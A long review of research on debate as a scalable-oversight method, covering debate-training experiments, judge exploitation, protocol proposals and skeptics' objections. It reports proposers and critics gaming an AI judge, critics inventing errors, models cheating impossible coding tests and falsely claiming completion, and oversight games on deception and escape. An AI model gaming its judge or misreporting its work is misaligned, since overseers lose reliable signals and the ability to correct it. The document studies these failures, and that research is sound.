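Except in the studies by Khan et al. and Arnesen et al., these experiments put little or no optimization pressure on the debaters. The researchers told ordinary models to argue, so the results measure the judge's accuracy on typical debates, not on debates where a model has searched for winning arguments.

A commenter on the forum post for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed a harder test for consultancy. Researchers would train the consultant to be convincing while rewarding it slightly for being wrong, to find out whether honesty wins because it is easier to defend or because the model had no reason to lie. A less demanding version would generate eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever the judge finds most convincing. The same idea could apply to debate.

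Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debaters' incentive to persuade the judge may not align with finding the truth. They propose that AI systems instead work together to resolve their disagreement.

Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, such as programs with tests or facts in a passage. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael gives a long report on public policy as an example of work that people would struggle to evaluate without help. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could split such work into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but they haven't tested this.

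Even a more accurate judge might not produce a more truthful model. According to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, most published experiments test debate only as a way of evaluating answers. To find out whether debate makes the answers more accurate, researchers need to optimize the debaters to win and then check whether what they say is accurate.

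## Does training on debate stop models from exploiting the judge?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained debaters to win and checked their answers against a key that the judge never saw. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training began slightly below that level but soon overtook it, as a new AI system might overtake the older one that supervises it. The judge stayed the same throughout training, so any weakness it had at the start could still be exploited.

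They compared three kinds of training:

- No critic: the model (the proposer) writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- Debate: a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides.
- Answer key: the model earns a reward for matching the correct answer, with no judge. This shows roughly how well the training could go.

One model played both proposer and critic, with different instructions for each role, and could reason privately before writing. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

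### With and without a critic

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The judge also got worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The proposer had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add remarks aimed at the judge that had nothing to do with the maths. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge was still the same model.

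Fooling the judge also seems easier to learn than maths. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but the gap was smaller for the model that learned from the judge's approval. A trick that works on the judge probably works on any problem, while a mathematical technique solves only some.

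With a critic, the reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The judge also stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, training with the answer key scored 77.30, training with debate scored 74.74, and training without a critic scored 72.63. Debate therefore achieved 2.11 of the 4.67 points that the answer key gained over training without a critic, or 45%.

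Comparing peaks favors training without a critic, because the researchers used the answer key to find each peak. A developer without a key could easily train well past the peak. With debate, training past it did little harm, and Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two extra points.

They also tried two remedies that don't involve an opponent, and both did worse than the plain version without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led the proposer to exploit the judge faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell more quickly after the peak.

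In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and hypothesize that a model strongly optimized against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. Every model they trained on the judge's approval without a critic found and exploited such flaws. But all their judges were versions of one small model, so the claim about much more intelligent judges is a guess.

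### How secure is the gain?

Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is too high. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence, although they tend to fail together when the problem is hard. If the effective number of independent solutions were a quarter of the actual number, the same method would give about 93%.

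The 45% is less certain than the gain. Even if every solution were independent, the paper's margins of error would allow anything from about 17% to 79%. One reason is that the researchers trained only one model on the answer key, compared with three without a critic and four with debate.

The proposer also learned more slowly in debate training. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning might delay exploitation by itself, and the three runs without a critic can't rule this out because they differed only in their random seeds. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the proposer still learned enough maths to pass the best accuracy of the models trained without a critic, and its accuracy then held steady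 for more than half of the training.

### Good answers from a bad judge

A debate can improve the proposer's answers without keeping the judge reliable. To see how, it helps to look at the measure that Kenton and colleagues used for the judge, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

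TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Here are three made-up judges, each of whom sees 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC | Extra reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
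| Fooled by the proposer | 70 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| Fooled by the critic | 14 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

The last column is the proposer's incentive to be right. If the judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, a proposer with accuracy p earns on average:

reward = b + p × (a − b)

Greater accuracy increases a model's expected reward as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. A critic that persuades the judge to reject most correct answers may also make it reject more incorrect ones. Many training methods also compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which attempts are reinforced.

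This probably explains a smaller experiment from 2026, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both proposer and critic on competition maths and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. The proposer's answers improved more with debate than without a critic, though less than with an answer key. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language, but the proposer kept improving.

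Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they weakened their judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic invented errors, training didn't correct this, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers use only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. Training requires only that the critic's case be more effective when the answer is flawed, which it should be.

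That argument works only while the judge still favors correct answers over wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, a and b are both zero, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The judge's verdicts also become useless for anything else, such as checking the finished model. Because one model plays both roles, developers release a model that has been trained to bluff, even though they discard its critiques. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer's solutions late in training contained less manipulation with a critic than without one, which is somewhat reassuring. It is unknown whether the critic's behavior would spread to other kinds of work.

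### Keeping the critic in check

In early trials of the DeepMind experiment without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards length, as many evaluators are, and the critic learned to exploit this faster than the proposer improved.

Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by penalizing critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training went similarly at all three limits, though the critic became more aggressive at 150 words. They conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The researchers also needed some trial and error to find the restriction, and they could tell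 that it worked because they had an answer key.

Asking the critic to be honest made no difference by the end of training. One version of its instructions told it that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did with either version. Some of its objections pointed to steps the proposer had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

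Training with the reward also overcame bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about its usual peak. This happened both with and without a critic, so it is evidence about the strength of rewards rather than about debate. An instruction is also a milder form of misalignment than a goal the model has learned.

Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the truth instead of for winning, using an answer key and a proposer that didn't change. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the *judge* to reach the correct verdict. It could therefore learn which solutions were wrong, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been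 too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

This result is some evidence against the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell. A critic rewarded for winning found effective methods early in training, while a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth struggled. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the second critic had to defend correct solutions. A developer without an answer key also couldn't use the second kind of reward.

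Part of the critic's advantage comes from going second. It can tailor its attack to the proposer's solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack the critic thinks of. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't see this advantage as entirely bad, because it forces the proposer to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution. The critic in the Qwen experiment also spoke last, even in the version where the proposer could reply once.

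### When a reply helps

Letting the proposer answer the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge often believed it. Adding a reply from the proposer made the judge more reliable and the proposer's solutions more accurate. A proposer trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a reply was nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a critique alone.

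This fits the theory that extra rounds of argument help a weak judge settle questions beyond its ability. It also fits the study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals added almost nothing to one good critique but cautioned that they might still be useful in training. The replies themselves were disappointing, though, because the proposer wrote emphatically and accused the critic of various failings. The judge still went back to examining the mathematical details, perhaps because it could not easily decide between two emphatic, conflicting arguments.

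### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Debate training both adds a critic and makes that critic better at winning. Arcadia Alignment separated these two changes, using best-of-n selection as a cheap substitute for training. Its researchers chose 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly less than 60% of the time. For each question, the model wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker model scored the exchanges. The researchers imitated a trained proposer by favouring the highest-scoring answers, and a trained critic by favouring the most damaging critiques.

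On the programming questions, selecting answers without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Replacing it with a critic that picked the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three kinds of question. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more computing power. They gave the proposer extra room to think equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on the proofs the extra thinking helped more than the critic did.

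Kenton and colleagues report that in their preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic. If ordinary critics like these were enough, developers could avoid most of the problem of critics learning to fool the judge.

The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment applied much less pressure. When a best-of-10 procedure draws with replacement from 50 critiques, it uses the most damaging one only 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18%, of the time. Selection also starts over with each question, so the proposer can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. In real training it can, and over many steps it could learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. An ordinary critic might then work well at first and fail later. Arcadia's researchers raise this possibility and don't claim to have shown that training the critic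 is useless. Their estimates got noisier the harder they selected, so they could have missed a small benefit.

The critics were also handicapped because the researchers, to save money, didn't let the debaters reason privately. A critic would often list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt the critic.

### Training the judge as well

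In the experiments so far, the judge stayed the same while the debaters improved. An experiment from August 2026 let the judge learn too. It used a more elaborate version of the image game from the original debate paper. The judge sees four of an image's 36 squares and has to say what the image shows. In consultancy, one player names an answer and picks the four squares that best support it. In debate, an opponent picks half of the four squares and tries to make the judge doubt the first player's answer. The players make no spoken arguments, and a computer calculates the best moves exactly.

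The researchers controlled optimization pressure through quantilization, in which players choose at random among their better moves. They used six image sets and began with a fixed judge trained only on randomly chosen squares. In consultancy, the player's answers became less accurate as the pressure rose, by 3.1 percentage points on one set and up to 22.8 on another. With an opponent, accuracy at full pressure ranged from 4.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher than with no pressure.

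Debate prevented most of the damage, but it improved little on the baseline with no pressure, in which the player names the answer that the judge favours on average across random selections of squares. When both sides were equally strong, debate never beat this baseline by more than 2.9 points. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first player away from the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge.

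When the researchers trained the judge on the squares the players actually chose, debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, the player's answers were right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate, once the judge could see which answer the player was defending. These judges had learned to believe the player's claim nearly every time, but they caught enough false claims to make honesty the better strategy.

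The researchers trained the judge on the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant for. The result therefore doesn't show that developers facing those questions should train the judge rather than give it an opponent. The game may also be a poor test of debate's main theoretical benefit, which is to help a judge who has the evidence but can't work through it, because here the judge lacked evidence. Random squares from a picture of a seven also tend to suggest a seven, whereas random lines from a long report might suggest nothing or the wrong conclusion.

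### A protocol that didn't get off the ground

Prover-estimator debate is designed for arguments whose errors neither side can find. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an attempt to train it on the QuALITY reading questions, mostly with one-billion-parameter Llama models. Larger AI models checked the last subclaim instead of people.

They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gives a subclaim and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The score fluctuated during training but did not steadily improve, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the initial model. In a transcript from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were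 supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory even when ordinary training can't find the honest strategy. They don't consider this a refutation of the protocol, but they say the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. The experiment can't really support that second claim, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the final checks were noisy. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed, but the largest completed only 120 rounds of training in four days.

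The game also differed from the one in the theory, because the estimator learned from labels showing which subclaims were true instead of by playing against the prover for opposing rewards. More importantly, the prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show whether a skilled prover would exploit the estimator. It does show that a model needs considerable ability before the protocol produces any training signal. Unless the prover can break a claim into sensible parts and the estimator can assess them, the rewards are mostly noise.

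### Why the results differ

Adding an opponent generally made answers more accurate when the judge was fixed and there was enough optimization pressure. This was true for the Gemini and Qwen models, Claude's selected answers and the image game. The results differ mainly in whether the judge remained reliable, and the limit on the critic's length may explain much of that difference. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or about 570 words, nearly four times the limit in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit, their critic dominated the debate too. The Llama judge was also weak, although a stronger judge in the same study declined in the same way, but more slowly.

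For debate to improve answers, the problems must also be hard enough that the proposer has room to improve and the judge can't already tell right from wrong. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, it was almost perfect from the start, and training with debate, without a critic, and with an answer key gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for that model, and that this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. Even with the Llama judge, accuracy rose without a critic, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, debate had brought accuracy close to the maximum on two of the three kinds of question, so a better critic could add little there.

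The evidence is limited. The published Qwen curves come from one run for each method, and the researchers say they put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic. The DeepMind result comes from eight runs with one family of models and one private set of problems. Carro and colleagues, who discuss both experiments, call debate a promising way to train models but consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

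All of these tasks also have known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are more interested in tasks that don't, such as judging writing quality or doing open-ended research, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. They suggest measuring success on such tasks by training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of an answer key. Liu and colleagues used that design for creative writing, and their models learned to fool both the small judge and the powerful one.

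## Why do skeptics doubt that an opponent is enough?

In the DeepMind experiment, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques, and they needed an answer key to know that the limit had helped. Skeptics doubt that such fixes will keep working on harder questions and with more capable systems. Some of their doubts are about current protocols, and a better design might resolve them. Others would apply to any protocol that ends with a judge reading text that an AI system wrote to win.

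### Two persuaders instead of one

Developers reward the critic for convincing the judge, just as they reward the model it criticizes. A judge who can't resist one manipulative system then has to deal with two. Some skeptics call debate RLHF with extra steps. They think that it would work only if developers could make the critic honest, and that developers who could do that wouldn't need a debate.

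Defenders reply that debate needs a critic capable enough to win when it is right, and rules that make honesty a winning strategy, but that the critic need not care about the truth. They admit that the theorems often show that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one, and that reinforcement learning may not find it. They also assume that the judge wants the truth, which is reasonable for a human judge but less obvious for an AI.

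Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure whether the truth has the advantage. A system argues for the true answer, and the judge estimates how probable that answer is. In a separate conversation, the same system argues for the false answer. The measure is:

score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the case for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. This judge is easy to persuade, but a system would still do better by telling the truth. A judge who believed everything would give both answers a probability of 1, so the difference would be zero. Yet that judge might look accurate, because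 Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time when it was free to choose.

Sudhir and colleagues compared several methods on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave the truth the biggest advantage. A single unopposed argument, their stand-in for RLHF, gave it no more advantage than having the judge answer without hearing any argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the lone persuader, did worse than either. More persuasive debaters also gave the truth a larger advantage, the opposite of what skeptics would expect. But the liars were ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer, and errors in school maths are easy to point out.

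This doubt doesn't apply to every possible protocol, because the critic's goal doesn't matter if true objections work sufficiently better than false ones. It has more support as a claim about current protocols, since critics that learned to win also learned to invent errors.

### Errors that survive a good rebuttal

Even if the critic is right and explains the error clearly, the judge may be unable to follow the explanation, or the original answer may have influenced the judge through something other than argument.

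MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could influence someone by a method that would make no sense to them even after they saw it. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know. He thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, and cites optical illusions and hypnosis as evidence. A critic could therefore point out the method without undoing its effect.

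This claim applies to any protocol with a human judge, but it concerns systems far more capable than today's. Optical illusions also offer some reassurance, because people who see two equal lines as unequal can measure them and trust the measurement.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), including Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, give a less exotic version in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that this research could be misleading even if no system intends to deceive anyone, because training on human approval removes mainly the errors that people notice. Suppose 100 papers each contain an error, and reviewers would catch 80 of the errors. If training prevents 76 of those 80 and none of the others, 24 flawed papers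 remain, and reviewers would miss the errors in 20 of them.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, a system might name a test for deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", and the model taking it could infer from the name that it is being tested. A critic would be useful here because the problem is obvious once someone mentions it, but would be less useful if an argument relied on concepts that people don't have.

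Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that models already produce false successes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these failures, so these examples don't show that models' errors escape notice.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's list was more optimistic, arguing that checking a proof is easier than writing one and that developers can make raters less fallible by splitting up their task, giving them AI-written critiques and hiring more skilled people. Others in the thread replied that a system searching enough possible outputs will find any gap in the checks.

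### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Irving and colleagues at AISI, proposes a defence that works even if the judge never understands the correction. Alice tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may change the judge's answers however he likes on up to a small share, ε, of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds no matter which answers, up to that share, are wrong.

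The new rule, which lets Bob overrule the judge, protects against the judge's mistakes but makes some true answers impossible to defend. In the debate about counting primes, Alice could defend a false total because the judge thought that 91 was prime. Bob can now overrule the judge on 91 and win. But if Alice's total were correct, a dishonest Bob could overrule the judge on a real prime, such as 97, and defeat her, because her total depends on every number. Her claim that most studies support a drug is less vulnerable. If 40 of 60 studies support the drug and Bob overrules the judge on six of those 40, the remaining 34 are still a majority.

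The post acknowledges a serious gap, which is that someone has to decide which questions ε is a share of. There are two obvious choices:

- The questions people normally answer. If there are a million of these, an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule the judge on 10,000. That could cover all 60 drug studies, so he could win whether or not the drug works.
- The questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. Developers can find out what these are, but they would have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. The debaters may have chosen them because people find them confusing.

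A commenter asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the correct answers. A reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of larger teams of experts with more time. Another option was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method is worrying because it bases the safety margin on how much the work can tolerate rather than how often people are wrong.

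Bob also can't list in advance every answer he would overrule. The post suggests saving a copy of him before the debate, asking the copy about each question as it comes up, and testing it on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal beforehand. The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it covers wrong answers to particular questions but doesn't help if something in the debate impairs the judge's reasoning about everything.

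A simpler remedy, which AISI lists among its open research problems, is to give more weight to judges who are more confident. This helped when Carro and colleagues pooled people's verdicts. It would backfire on questions like those studied by Recchia and colleagues, whose participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

### Questions with no decisive flaw

A critic can refute a false count of primes by pointing to one number, but a bad economic forecast or military strategy may have no single decisive error that a critic can point to. Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect a powerful system's plan and tell whether it will have good consequences, because the plan has to work in a world they only partly understand.

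Bowkis and colleagues apply this doubt to debate in more detail. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Debaters can break the question into smaller ones, such as how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. But experts may disagree about that too. The method still helps if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true.

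Combining the answers is the harder problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of danger is about 5%. That is 50 times higher, even though each paper may have reported its results correctly.

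A good critic could raise a short, decisive objection by pointing out the shared theory. But some connections are harder to spot, because papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses are unrelated, and knowing one result doesn't help you guess whether the coins match, but knowing both tells you for certain.

Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this doubt because its guarantee allows for errors that occur together, but the guarantee is loose. If each of the ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion holds unless at least five are wrong, the guarantee only limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to 20%. That limit is far too high to show that a risk is as low as one in 1,000.

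Bowkis and colleagues criticize existing protocols and suggest ways to test better ones. Researchers could have non-experts judge questions that experts can answer reliably, or have AI systems continue research projects whose results came out after the systems' training data ended. The same approach would work for forecasts, since their outcomes eventually become known.

Questions of value are different because no later result settles them. When Carro and colleagues staged debates about moral dilemmas, the AI judge usually chose the same side no matter who was arguing. That may be acceptable if a debate is supposed to reveal what the judge would think after hearing the best arguments. But if the judge's values are mistaken, no protocol that relies on the judge's verdict can be expected to correct them.

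### A gap that keeps growing

Even if debate works today, the debaters will become more capable while human judges stay much the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* attempts to put numbers on this doubt. Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, and estimated how these ratings rise with general ability, which they measured by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena. The overseer's chance of winning is:

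P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Oversight can also be done in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer wins 91% of games against equally capable opponents and 50% against opponents 400 points stronger. Adding one intermediate model splits the 400-point gap into two steps, each with a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%, because more steps can fail.

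With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these chances of overseeing a system 400 points stronger:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify and eliminate the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
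| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who flipped a coin would score 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

To get these figures, Engels and colleagues assume that ratings keep rising in a straight line with general ability and that success at one step doesn't affect the next. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because they partly reflect what users like. The deceptive models were instructed to deceive, and training might have produced better liars. Since more capable debaters did no better, the 51.7% is probably due more to the judges' weakness than to the debaters' skill at lying.

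The estimate for debate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would do better by cooperating than by competing, which would defeat any protocol that relies on opposition. However, directly opposed rewards leave the systems less to gain from cooperating.

The usual reply to the growing gap between judge and debaters is that developers can improve the judge too. They can use last year's model to judge this year's, so that the gap need not widen, or retrain the judge on the tricks that fooled it. Retraining worked well in the image game, but there the researchers had the true answers to train on.

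Skeptics object that no current model is fully aligned with what its developers want, so each generation would pass its faults to the next and perhaps add new ones. Defenders answer that faults could instead decrease, because a more capable model may be better at finding situations where its successor would misbehave, and developers could then train the successor on those. No experiment has followed such a chain long enough to show which effect is stronger. The doubt therefore applies to any protocol with a fixed judge but is unresolved for protocols whose judges improve.

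### Relying on the opponent alone

Wentworth (2022), in *Godzilla Strategies*, compares plans such as debate to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He thinks the city's mayor should reject the plan even if its designers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of, because something unforeseen will go wrong. People would rely on the AI systems to notice errors, so they might be unable to recover from one that the systems missed or concealed.

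Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about recovering from mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

Several commenters on *Godzilla Strategies* objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers, for example, store data with error-correcting codes. Wentworth replied that those codes rest on a solid mathematical theory, and that AI oversight has nothing comparable. Combining safeguards also works better when they fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of problems will all miss a given problem only one time in 1,000. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss it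 one time in ten. Debaters and AI judges built from similar models may well share blind spots.

Another commenter argued that weaker parties usually do better when stronger ones compete for their approval, as customers do when companies compete and voters do when politicians face rivals. Setting two systems against each other also takes no more total AI power than having both on the same side. Wentworth answered that in a fight between Godzillas, people have about as much influence as a buzzing fly. That seems right for powerful systems acting freely in the world, but less so for debate training, where the judge decides which side gets the reward.

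Wentworth later clarified that he mainly objects to using one AI system to protect people from another as the *primary* safeguard. He accepts that it could be part of a plan that solved the hard problems another way, for instance with excellent tools for understanding what happens inside a model. He thinks those tools would provide nearly all the safety, and that the opposing system might add more complexity than protection. This objection applies to any protocol used as the only safeguard, and less to using debate in training while people can still check many of the results by other means.
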